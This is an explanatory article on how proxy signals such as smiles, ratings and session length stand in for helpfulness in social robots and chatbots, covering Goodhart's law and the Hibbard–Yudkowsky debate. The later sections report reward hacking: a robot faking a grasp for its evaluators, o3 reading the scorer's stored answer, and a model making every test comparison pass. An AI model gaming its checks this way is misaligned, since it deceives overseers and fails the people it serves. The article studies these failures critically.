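# Specifying goals for social robots: proxy signals and intended helpfulness

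## What is a proxy signal, and how does it differ from the goal?

A social robot is a physical robot that works mainly by interacting with people, through speech, gesture, gaze or touch. Examples include Pepper and Nao, two humanoid robots common in research. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, reviewed the published definitions and found that two features were prominent, having a body and being able to communicate. A companion system is any robot, toy or chatbot designed to keep up a continuing relationship with its user. A chatbot that asks on Tuesday how Monday's job interview went is a companion system, even though it has no body.

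A social robot's intended goal is the good it is there to do for a person, such as making a grandfather less lonely at home or getting a patient in a clinic to take her tablets on time. No sensor can measure loneliness, so developers work with things they can record, such as smiles, words of praise, and the length of a conversation. Each of these is a proxy signal, something measurable that stands in for the intended goal. If a widower talks to a chatbot about his grief and then gives it five stars, the stars are the proxy signal and any easing of his grief is the intended goal.

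The difference matters more because many machines learn from these signals instead of only recording them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. A robot in a shop doorway might try three greetings and settle on the one that gets the most people to stop. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, which here is 1 when a passer-by stops and 0 when nobody does. The policy is the rule, usually learned, that the system uses to choose its next action. For example, the robot's policy might be to wave at groups and speak to people who are alone.

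In the standard formal description, the robot receives at each step a representation of its situation, takes an action and receives a reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where each R is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. The intended goal appears nowhere in this sum. It enters only through the designer's choice of R, and the training procedure will accept any behaviour that makes the total large. Akalin and Loutfi list this freedom among the attractions of the method, since the designer encodes a goal and the robot devises its own way of reaching it. They also report the name that roboticists have for the difficulty of choosing R well, the "curse of goal specification". Their own example of what a social robot might optimise is user satisfaction, and some of the studies they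 survey build the reward from engagement, comfort or attention.

People cannot score everything a chatbot says, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate or react to a behaviour and supplies the reward in their place. A company might collect ratings of ten thousand replies, train a model to predict the ratings of new replies, and use those predictions as the chatbot's reward. The chatbot then learns from an estimate of people's ratings, which are themselves a proxy signal for the goal.

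### An invented example

Suppose an older woman lives alone with a robot. Each evening, the robot chooses either to tell jokes, prompt her to call her daughter, or remind her to take her medicine. A camera records whether she smiles. Suppose also that someone could score exactly how much each action helps her, though no real developer can. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| What the robot does | Chance of a smile each evening | Benefit each evening | Expected smiles in 30 evenings | Benefit in 30 evenings |
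|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 0.8 | 1 | 24 | 30 |
| Prompt to call her daughter | 0.4 | 5 | 12 | 150 |
| Medicine reminder | 0.1 | 6 | 3 | 180 |
| Ten evenings of each | varies | varies | 13 | 120 |

If the reward is 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise, the robot will learn to tell jokes every evening, because jokes have the highest expected reward, 0.8. Over 30 evenings, that policy yields 24 smiles and 30 units of benefit. A robot that spends ten evenings on each action gets 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 smiles but delivers 10 + 50 + 60 = 120 units of benefit. The joking robot therefore gets nearly twice as many smiles while doing the woman a quarter as much good. This happens even though the camera is accurate, she enjoys the jokes, and the robot has learned the policy that maximises its reward.

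The example simplifies real life in two ways. First, an action has the same benefit each time the robot repeats it, which is why thirty reminders rank highest. In reality, a daughter may stop answering if her mother calls thirty evenings in a row. Second, ranking the actions by smiles gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by benefit. In a real home, the two rankings would probably agree some of the time, and the developer would not know when.

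### Three ways for a signal and a goal to come apart

The joking robot goes wrong because a smile leaves out part of the goal. The woman's face shows accurately enough whether something has amused her, but her family hoped for much more than amusement when they bought the robot. They also wanted her to take her tablets, and her smile doesn't show whether she has.

The robot may also detect a smile when she is not cheerful. She may be smiling at a bad joke out of politeness, or the software may have logged a wince as a smile. The robot would then be rewarded without having cheered her up, so it would learn the wrong lesson even if cheering her up were its only goal. How often this happens is an empirical question.

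The robot can also change the signal without changing what it stands for. Suppose it learns that saying "smile for the camera" produces a smile on nineteen evenings out of twenty. It will drop the jokes, since 0.95 is higher than 0.8, and she will be no happier than before. A chatbot that asks for five stars before it says goodnight does the same thing.

Better software will stop the robot from counting winces, and a sensor on the pillbox will add some of the missing benefit to the reward. Neither remedy helps once the robot can act on the measurement directly. The sensor even gives the robot another way to do this, because it can now earn reward by getting her to open the lid.

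### The dispute over happiness as a reward

Long before companion products were common, two writers argued about whether a machine could safely learn from signs of human approval. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed this in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column on machines far more capable than people. He distrusted fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and he imagined a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to have values that would guide their learning. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced a behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. In current terms, the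 recogniser is a reward model, and the complex machine learns from it by reinforcement.

Hibbard was more careful in the column than his critics sometimes allowed. He also wanted machines to predict future happiness, and suggested health and wealth as further measures. He warned against using a single number such as average happiness, which might reward a machine for the deaths of unhappy people. He also suggested that a machine might receive positive value when people want to be with it, so that it would try to attract their company without forcing itself on them. This suggestion uses engagement as a reward, and it reads differently now that companion products exist.

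Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that a powerful enough machine would produce the expressions of happiness without the happiness. In a mailing-list exchange of May 2003 he wrote that a euphoric drug would satisfy such a reward, and so would vast numbers of microscopic mannequins. The system would seem to work until it had the power to do either. Hibbard (2003) replied on the same list that intelligence consists in modelling the long-term effects of one's behaviour, so an intelligent machine would learn that happiness goes with family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends, and that drug addiction goes with misery. He used himself as an example, saying that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleases him, yet he never considers drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. The reply is appealing, but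 it assumes that he has come to care about his wife herself and not just the sound. The two men disagreed about whether a machine rewarded for the sound would come to do the same.

The quarrel resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used the 2001 column as an example of technical failure. If such a machine became superintelligent, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" He supported the point with a story about an army project. A neural network had learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks, or so its builders believed, until it emerged that the tank photographs came from cloudy days and the others from sunny ones. The network had learned the weather. (The story may be a legend: in a footnote to a later printing of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2012), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, admits that he could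 not find a first-hand report.)

*Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) called the scenario self-contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to take control of the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. Hibbard added in an email of 5 June 2006 that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human.

Yudkowsky's answer distinguishes telling two things apart from sorting them as someone wants. In an email of 6 June 2006, he rejected the charge of stupidity, arguing that the tank network's result was foolish only compared with what its programmers had in mind. He set out the argument at length in a 2008 post, *Magical Categories*. In his example, a machine is trained on three smiles, marked positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, marked negative. It later meets a molecular smiley-face. Two rules can fit all the training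 examples equally well, yet one counts the new object as a smile and the other does not. The number of candidate rules is enormous. A black-and-white image 256 pixels square can take 2 to the power 65,536 forms, and the number of ways to divide those forms into smiles and non-smiles is 2 to the power of that number. The rule the machine adopts depends on how it generalises, and more intelligence does not by itself make it generalise as its builders hoped.

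In an email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard replied that people face the same problem and solve it. He argued that they agree well enough about what counts as a human or a smile to understand one another, and that a capable learner rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to agree too. On 7 June he had already repudiated the part of his 2001 proposal that fixed the recogniser in advance, though he kept long-term human happiness as the basic value. In his 2004 version, the machine is continually retrained to recognise happiness as people agree on it, and the happiness it recognises reinforces everything else. He asked Yudkowsky to attack a strong version of the plan, for instance one that counts a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that the machine gains nothing by killing unhappy people.

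Hibbard has the stronger argument about recognition. Image software now routinely distinguishes a drawn smiley from a human face, and a system trained on enough human judgements can follow the consensus in ordinary cases. But Yudkowsky also objected that even a machine with a perfect concept of a smile would, once powerful enough, wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The retrained recogniser has the same weakness, because a machine rewarded for expressions of agreement can manufacture those too. Hibbard's appeal to long-term happiness would rule out the wired faces if the machine had a measure of long-term happiness that it could not also manufacture, but he did not supply one.

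Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sides with Hibbard and suggests separate code to compare the machine's motives with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had already foreseen that such a machine might rewire the programmers until they approved. Loosemore finds this odd, since a machine that must ask before it acts would have to ask before it rewired anyone. He is right about that kind of machine, but one rewarded for the programmers' satisfaction afterwards would not have to ask first. The philosopher Colin Allen, in a comment printed with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, objects instead that Yudkowsky goes straight to a superhuman machine without explaining how engineers would get there. That is fair, and neither man offered an experiment.

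The same problem can arise with a robot in a living room, which cannot build mannequins but can say "smile for the camera". As Yudkowsky (2015) writes in *The Value Loading Problem*, "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted". By the time of the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Hibbard worried more about a machine that learns its owners' values perfectly and serves them at everyone else's expense than about one that fails to learn human values.

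### Goodhart's law

Economists had already described the general problem as Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and goes back to his 1975 paper on British monetary policy, "Problems of monetary management". In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) illustrate it with schools. Once test scores become the target, teachers may teach to the test, and the scores become a poorer guide to how well students are educated. The paper uses the term "proxy failure" for this and similar cases in economics, neuroscience and ecology. It claims that wherever an imperfect proxy decides what gets rewarded or selected, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal, though the failure is often only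 partial. In our example, even the robot that only tells jokes brings the woman 30 units of benefit in a month.

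## What do smiles, praise, ratings and time spent measure?

Of the signals that a companion's developers can record, the evidence is fullest for smiles, which psychologists have studied for decades.

### Smiles

People may smile because they are happy or because somebody is there to see it. Bowling helps to separate the two, because a bowler faces the pins when the ball hits them and turns round to her friends a few seconds later. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and Emotional Messages of Smiling*, observed 1,793 balls and found that bowlers often smiled while looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second study, of 166 balls, bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins and often smiled while facing their friends. *The Psychology of Smiling*, a popular account of the work, reports that after a strike or spare, 4% of bowlers smiled before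 they turned round and 42% smiled afterwards.

Kraut and Johnston found that good fortune made some difference in other settings. At a hockey game, where they observed 3,726 faces, fans smiled after events that favoured their team as well as when they were socially involved. Among 663 pedestrians, talking made smiles much more likely, and pleasant weather only slightly more likely.

People also smile when things go badly. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) describes an experiment in which 27 graduate students tried out a web form designed to fail. A timer ran on the screen, and a notice falsely claimed that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. The form kept returning errors and rejected every answer to its CAPTCHA, and the program then asked the students to tell the camera why they had been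 so slow. After the researchers excluded three students who had seen through the trick, close to 90% of the rest had smiled, despite reporting significant frustration. In a separate experiment, 15 employees of a large company described a frustrating experience and tried to look frustrated. Close to 90% of them did not smile, so people evidently don't think of smiling as part of looking frustrated.

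A robot that mishears an old man three times may therefore get a smile each time. Another person might not interpret those smiles much better. Hoque and colleagues showed ten people 34 silent clips of smiles, 14 from a funny video and 20 from the web form. The viewers correctly labelled 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones, below the 59% the researchers count as chance. Software that tracked how each smile rose and fell got 92% of the clips right, including all the frustrated ones. This suggests that the timing of a smile holds information that its presence alone does not. But the sample is small, and the researchers warn that their way of testing the software can overstate its accuracy.

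Hoque and colleagues suggest that the students, who were alone in the room, may have been smiling to cope or to communicate with an imagined listener. They cite an experiment by the psychologist Alan Fridlund in which people watched a pleasant video. Those who believed that their friends were watching the same video in another room smiled as much as those whose friends sat beside them. If an imagined audience can make people smile more, a robot with eyes and a voice probably can too.

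### How much does a face reveal?

How well a robot can judge happiness from smiles depends on how often happy people smile and how often people smile for other reasons. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) calls the first reliability and the second specificity, and reviews the evidence on both for six emotions, including happiness. On reliability, it cites a meta-analysis that pooled 76 studies of 4,487 people in total. The correlation between the intensity of the expected expression and a measure of the emotion averaged .31, so either one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. People made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average.

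Winning may not produce the expected smile. The review describes two field studies in which researchers looked for Duchenne smiles in judo fighters who had just won their matches. A Duchenne smile raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and many people take it as the mark of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners produced one in the first study, all during a social interaction, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being.

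Barrett and colleagues found that most studies do not report how often an expression appears without the emotion, which is needed to calculate specificity. Developers need this rate to interpret the smiles a robot learns from. In a hypothetical example, a woman is happy half the time and smiles in 40% of her happy moments. If she also smiles in 10% of her other moments, four in five of her smiles occur when she is happy. If she smiles in 30% of her other moments, perhaps out of politeness, the share falls to four in seven. A developer who knows only the 40% figure cannot tell how often her smiles indicate happiness.

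The software also makes errors. According to the review, programs that detect facial movements agree with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit photographs taken from the front. In a 2017 competition that used less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83%. These figures cover only whether certain muscles moved, and inferring a feeling from the movement can add further errors. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the expected expressions are too unreliable to justify inferring a person's emotional state from them, though they do not think faces are meaningless.

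Defenders of expression reading dispute how to interpret these numbers. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled the studies that had coded full expressions and found that emotion and expression occur together with an average effect of only .13. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-occur with Predicted Facial Signals*, reply that the same meta-analyses contain an association 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

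Another defence is that the six textbook faces are too simple a test. Keltner, Sauter and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expression*, argue from dozens of newer studies that people signal more than 20 emotions, through patterns that change over time and involve more than the face. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used neural networks to analyse 45,231 videos of people reacting in North America, Europe and Japan, and describes 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Happiness may also be one of the easier emotions to read. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), it was one of only three emotions out of 13 that actors portrayed with moderate reliability and specificity. But the web-form experiment gives a reason to distrust posed faces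 like these.

Both sides can be right. An association that is large by the standards of social psychology is good evidence that feelings influence facial expressions, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether one woman enjoyed a joke on a particular evening. Averaging over many evenings would help if the errors were random, but politeness consistently inflates the number of smiles.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested whether people's reactions show that an event was good or bad for them, which is closer to what a robot needs to know. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi whose earnings determined their own pay. The taxi gained 6 points for collecting a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The experimenters told the viewers that a camera was recording their reactions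 but did not ask them to express anything. Six of the researchers then watched the recordings beside a version of the game that hid what each object was, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value.

The researchers scored each ranking from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the reverse, so guessing would average 0. The six people averaged .209, with individual averages from −.176 to .569, and only the best of them clearly beat chance. The reactions contained usable information, but most people could not extract much of it. The conditions were also favourable, because the viewers had money at stake and little else to react to. In a kitchen, a person may be smiling at something on the radio rather than at what the robot did. Cui and colleagues add that reactions come after a variable delay, and sometimes before the event, so a robot may also credit the wrong action. Despite these problems,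 engineers have trained robots on smiles.

### Praise and ratings

Praise and ratings are explicit feedback, meaning judgements that a person gives on purpose. Developers don't have to guess whether she is judging the robot, but her words may not refer to what it has just done. *Robot Learning from Feedback*, an encyclopaedia-style entry by Broekens, explains that people teaching a robot mix judgements of its past actions with encouragement for the next one and attempts to direct its attention. Someone who says "good, good" as the robot approaches the right door may be urging it on. If the robot treats the words as a reward for its last action, it may learn to stop in the hallway. Broekens concludes that developers cannot simply equate human feedback with reward.

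People also soften their judgement of someone who is listening, and they may do the same for a machine. Hoque and colleagues suggested this as a possible explanation for their students' smiles, citing the claim of Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass that people treat computers much as they treat other people. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), by Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney, reported experiments that tested the idea. Participants worked with a computer and then answered questions about how well it had performed. Some answered on the same computer, some on a different one and some on paper. Those who used the same computer rated it more favourably than the others did.

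The effect may depend on how familiar the machine is. Evelien Heyselaar repeated an early experiment on this effect and reported in *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (2023) that people no longer treated a desktop computer as they would a person. She suggests that the social response may occur only with emerging technology. If so, people today are more likely to be polite to a talking robot than to a desktop computer, though her experiment did not test a robot. A developer could measure the effect directly by asking half the users to tell the robot their rating of it and the other half to write their rating on paper in another room. The difference between the two averages would estimate how much of the score is courtesy.

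Novelty can also inflate a score. In a 2004 report on a field trial in a Japanese elementary school, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues found that children interacted with an English-speaking robot often in the first week and much less in the second. The researchers counted interactions, but the same excitement would probably raise a rating given on the first day. Novelty is a bigger problem when a developer compares a new robot with a service people have had for years than when she compares two robots that are equally new to their users. Some of the new robot's lead over the older service may disappear within a month. Waiting to survey users creates a different problem, because people who have stopped using the robot may no longer respond.

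### Time spent

Developers need no camera or questionnaire to record how long an interaction lasts. Another measure is the number of people who gather round a robot, and Broekens describes a robot museum guide that learned from this. The usual argument for such measures is that people's actions reveal what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. If a man talks to a chatbot for an hour, he presumably prefers the conversation to anything else he could have been doing.

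In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model mathematically how this inference fails. They compare a user to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. The platform's only aim in their model is to make its users happy, but all it can observe is how long they stay.

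The model divides the user into two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item, such as a post or a video, whenever the current one appeals to it. The considered self thinks ahead about whether staying is worthwhile, but it can end the session only when the current item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as what the user really wants.

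A simplified case, with invented numbers, leaves out the two selves and keeps only the difference between staying and benefiting. Suppose each minute with a chatbot is worth 1 to the user and costs her 2, because she would otherwise be asleep. After each minute, she stays on with probability q. She always spends the first minute, reaches the second with probability q and the third with probability q², so the expected length in minutes is

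1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

Each minute has a net value of 1 − 2 = −1, so the session has an expected net value of −1/(1 − q). Now suppose the developer makes the chatbot harder to leave, and q rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Chance of staying on after each minute | Expected minutes | Net value if a minute is worth 1 and costs 2 | Net value if a minute is worth 3 and costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 | +2 |
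| 0.9 | 10 | −10 | +10 |

The session becomes five times as long and does her five times as much harm. In the last column, each minute does her more good than harm, so the longer session is five times as good for her. The developer's records are identical in both cases, with 2 minutes of use before the change and 10 after it.

The full model allows good and bad time within one session. Let c be the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more, and p the chance that impulse carries the user on regardless. Each item is worth v on average while she still wants more and nothing afterwards, and W is what she gives up by staying for it. Then, if she uses the platform at all,

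expected length = 1/(1 − c) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − c) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session she wants. The second covers the part after she has had enough, when she gains nothing and still loses W on every item. With invented values of v = 3 and W = 1, the same length can mean very different things:

| Version of the product | c | p | Expected items | Expected net value |
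|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |

Both changes double the length of a session, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the platform cannot distinguish the two changes by session length alone.

If the developer keeps raising p in the third version, sessions grow to about 15 items, at which point the user gains nothing overall. Beyond that, she expects visiting to leave her worse off, so she stops coming. The developer would see use climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and say that the people who publicly delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

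They also allow that tempting material can be beneficial. In another of their examples, more tempting items are also more valuable to the considered self. As temptation increases, session length and benefit rise together at first, but later the session keeps getting longer while the benefit falls.

The paper's theory is about feeds of posts and videos, so it cannot establish how often real companion products resemble the harmful cases. It does cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media appeared no less happy, and sometimes happier, which would be odd if time spent were a good measure of benefit. What a person gives up by spending the time, W, also varies a great deal. A student who stays up talking to a chatbot before an exam gives up a lot, while a widower with an empty evening may give up almost nothing, and an hour's conversation could be good for him. His considered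 judgment may also be wrong, for instance if he is ashamed of talking to a machine that is helping him.

The longer the real outcome takes to appear, the later a developer can discover that one of these signals is misleading. The delays in the table are rough estimates for a companion robot in the home and would differ for other goals.

| Signal | What it tracks | Main contaminant | Delay before the real outcome is known |
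|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | Passing pleasure and social contact | Politeness, including smiles of frustration | Hours for the evening's mood, weeks for loneliness |
| Spoken praise | Approval of what the robot did, or hope for what it will do next | Encouragement that the robot mistakes for a verdict | Days, once the person has acted on the robot's help |
| Rating | The person's overall judgement when asked | Courtesy towards the machine, and novelty | Weeks or months, once the novelty has worn off |
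| Time spent | Willingness to continue | Impulse, or having nothing else to do | Months, for effects on sleep, friendships and loneliness |

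## Why does a measure get worse when a system optimises it?

In 2017, two simulated robots earned high rewards without doing what their designers wanted. One came from a project by the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind to train robots without writing a reward by hand. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of short clips of a robot's behaviour and chose the better clip. A program fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the robot to score well on it. The program then showed them more pairs, mainly those where its prediction of their choice was least certain. According to OpenAI's post about the research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

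The post also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Even careful judges could have been fooled, because on a flat screen a hand in front of a ball looks much like a hand around one. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

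The other robot was an arm that Popov and colleagues (2017) were training to stack Lego bricks, in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They wanted it to put a red brick on top of a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside. The arm turned the red brick over instead. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) retell the case in *Specification gaming*, from a collection of around 60. According to a reply to the copy of *Specification gaming* on the forum LessWrong, the arm earned a fixed bonus once the underside was more than 3 cm up. A fuller reward would also have required the red brick to be the right way up and directly over the blue one. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can easily forget one such condition.

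"Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" defines specification gaming, also called reward hacking, as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. A weak learning algorithm might never discover that flipping a brick earns the same reward as stacking it, so a flawed reward can do more damage as algorithms improve. A system may also change what people want. The article's imaginary traffic system can please its users by giving good directions, or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. A companion robot could likewise satisfy a lonely person by becoming better company, or by leading them to expect less from company.

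### Gaming in recent models

Language models now do similar things when they write software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. The model's code instead searched the computer's memory and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that this was partly because models could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

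METR also asked o3 ten times whether such a strategy was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. This is relevant to the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, because Hibbard expected a capable machine to learn what people mean. The model could evidently tell what the user meant, but its training had not made it act on that.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about possible hacks and then trained it on programming tasks they knew to be vulnerable. The tests compared the model's answer with the right one. The model learned to return an object programmed to count as equal to anything, so every comparison succeeded. The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning will strengthen a hack once the model tries it, but not how often a model would invent the hack itself,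 since the researchers had supplied the idea.

Companions offer similar openings, and one chatbot trained to earn heart reactions took to saying goodbye.

### Proxy failure as a general process

These cases involve very different machines, but the same pattern also occurs without machines. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid residents for dead rats, and later for just the tails. Soon tailless rats were running about the city, and some residents began breeding rats for the bounty. John and colleagues use this story to explain the terms of their theory of proxy failure, which covers schools and markets as well as AI.

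John and colleagues describe a regulator that has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. In Hanoi, the colonial government was the regulator and the residents were the agents. For a companion robot, the regulator is the developer together with the training procedure, and the agents are the behaviours that training selects among, such as telling a particular joke. John and colleagues stress that agents need not intend to cheat, because selection keeps whatever scores well on the proxy.

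Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the situation is complex enough for some causes of a high score to be partly independent of the goal. For our older woman, a good night's sleep serves the goal but may never produce a smile. A well-timed joke serves the goal and raises the score, while asking her to "smile for the camera" raises only the score. Rewarding smiles should encourage more well-timed jokes, but it also favours asking her to smile and leaves less time for help that doesn't amuse her. John and colleagues add that actions serving only the proxy often seem to take less effort than actions serving both. They expect the danger to grow with the complexity of the situation, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously.

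They give three reasons why a regulator can rarely use the goal itself. It often can't observe the goal, it can't foresee every consequence of an action, and it needs a consistent way to rank its options, which in practice means a single score. Braganza had made a related point in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*: information about long-term outcomes arrives too late to be included in a proxy used to make decisions now. For example, a robot choosing what to say tonight can't wait until March to find out whether the woman is less lonely.

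The pressure need not win. John and colleagues describe several things that restrain it:

- A proxy can have a direct causal link to the goal that is hard to fake, as with some signals in biology.
- Scores can inflate while remaining informative. If every pupil's grade rises by the same amount, the grades still show who did best.
- The regulator may itself face selection. A firm that rewards the wrong thing for too long may go bankrupt.
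- Some loss of accuracy may be tolerable.

It is doubtful that the third restraint works for companion robots. A seller whose robots make people smile without helping them may keep its customers, because buyers also have trouble measuring help.

### The objections and the reply

In the 20 commentaries the journal printed on the theory, some commentators objected that one system's failure can be another's success. A companion that keeps a man talking past midnight may harm him and still do what its seller wants. Braganza, John and colleagues (2024), in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, replied that proxy failure exists only relative to a particular regulator, goal and agent. This seems right, so anyone who says a companion has failed must also say whose goal it failed to meet.

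Other commentators pointed out that a proxy can be bad before anybody optimises it. In reply, John and colleagues distinguished open proxy failure, where the proxy was poor for reasons outside the optimisation, from closed proxy failure, where optimisation made it worse. The two can call for opposite responses. Relying more on smiles may help the woman if the camera misses half of them but the robot still does her some good by pursuing them. It will increase the damage if the robot has begun to ask for smiles. Much of the evidence on polite and frustrated smiles concerns open failure, because nobody in those experiments was training a machine on the smiles.

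Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2024) proposed a diverse and changing pool of agents as a protection, and other commentators favoured using several proxies. The reply accepts that variety helps, since the weaknesses of one measure may offset those of another. But a robot that combines smiles, pillbox openings and phone calls into one consistent ranking is still maximising a single score, and it can do so through whichever part is easiest to inflate.

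### Four variants of Goodhart's law

John and colleagues explain when the pressure arises. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways it can make a measure worse: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant comes from luck. Suppose a robot tries a hundred remarks and keeps the one that got the best response. That remark is probably a good one, but the woman may also have been in an unusually good mood when she heard it. Choosing the highest score selects for favourable errors as well as good remarks, so the chosen remark tends to get a weaker response when the robot repeats it.

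In the extremal variant, the robot pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Perhaps the woman smiles between two and ten times on an ordinary evening, and she is happier on the evenings when she smiles more. This pattern gives no evidence about an evening with sixty smiles. A robot that gets sixty smiles may have exhausted her, or she may be smiling because she hopes it will stop.

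In the causal variant, the measure is correlated with the goal, but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. Suppose the records show that a user sleeps better after long conversations. She may both talk more and sleep better on days when her hip doesn't hurt. A robot that prolongs the conversation will not ease her hip pain and may keep her awake.

The adversarial variant requires someone else with their own aims. A company that supplies the robot's jokes and earns a fee for each smile has a reason to slip in requests for smiles. Similarly, if the woman learns that the robot reports a low mood to her daughter, she may smile at it every evening so that her daughter won't worry. Her smiles then become useless as a measure, though "adversarial" is a harsh word for what she is doing.

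One robot can have all four problems at once, and they need different checks. Repeating the best remark on several evenings will show whether its score was luck, but only an experiment that changes the length of conversations will reveal the causal mistake. *Building less-flawed metrics* also names a more basic cause, confusion about the goal. If the daughter bought the robot for her mother's safety and the mother keeps it for the jokes, no measure can be accurate until someone decides which goal it should track.

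### Choosing the best of a hundred actions

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each action has a true value V and the measurement adds an error E, so that the robot sees only the score

S = V + E

Let V and E be independent standard normal variables, so each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the variation in the score is therefore real. The robot tries 100 actions and keeps the one with the highest score.

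The variance of S is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5. V and E have the same distribution and contribute to S in the same way, so on average each supplies half of any given score. The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.8, and the rest of its score comes from E.

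| Actions tried | Average winning score | Winner's average true value | Average true value if the robot could see V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between score and value widens with each row of the table, but the value keeps rising. A developer who believed the scores would be too optimistic, yet she would still do better by searching more widely. In this example, optimising an imperfect measure leads to disappointment but not harm. More searching would make the woman worse off only if some other factor were added.

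Optimisation does more damage when the measure's errors are heavy-tailed. Under a bell curve, very large errors are extremely rare, so an exceptionally high score usually combines a good action with good luck. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Cauchy, produces enormous errors much more often. The largest of 100 Cauchy errors is more likely than not to exceed 40, while the largest true value is still around 2.5. The action with the biggest error therefore nearly always gets the highest score, and its true value averages less than 0.1. The robot would do better to try only ten actions. As the number of actions grows without limit, the expected benefit falls towards that of a random choice.

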